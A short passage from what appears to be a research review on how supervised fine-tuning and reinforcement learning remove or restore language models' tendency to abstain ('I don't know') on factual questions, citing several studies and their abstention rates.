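Later training can remove abstention just as easily. Gao and colleagues' answer-only SFT reduced it to 0.0% on all four question sets, including three not used for training. The drop was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which had abstained on 32.5% of NQ questions beforehand. Abstention also fell to zero when Shen and colleagues taught chat models new facts. Both studies used narrow datasets with an answer to every question, so they don't show how much abstention would survive training on a mixture that is mostly answers. Later training doesn't always reduce abstention. OLMo 3's official checkpoints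 abstained more after preference training than after SFT.

Whether a model can recover lost abstention depends on the training method. Shi and colleagues restored much of it with about 60 steps of SFT on "I don't know" examples. Gao and colleagues used only the reward for right answers in KARL's first stage, and reinforcement learning in the second stage then failed to restore abstention. The model never abstained during the second stage, so there were no abstentions to reinforce, and its final abstention rate was zero. When half of the first-stage data used KARL's rewards, the model still declined 18% of NQ questions after that stage and 41% after the second.
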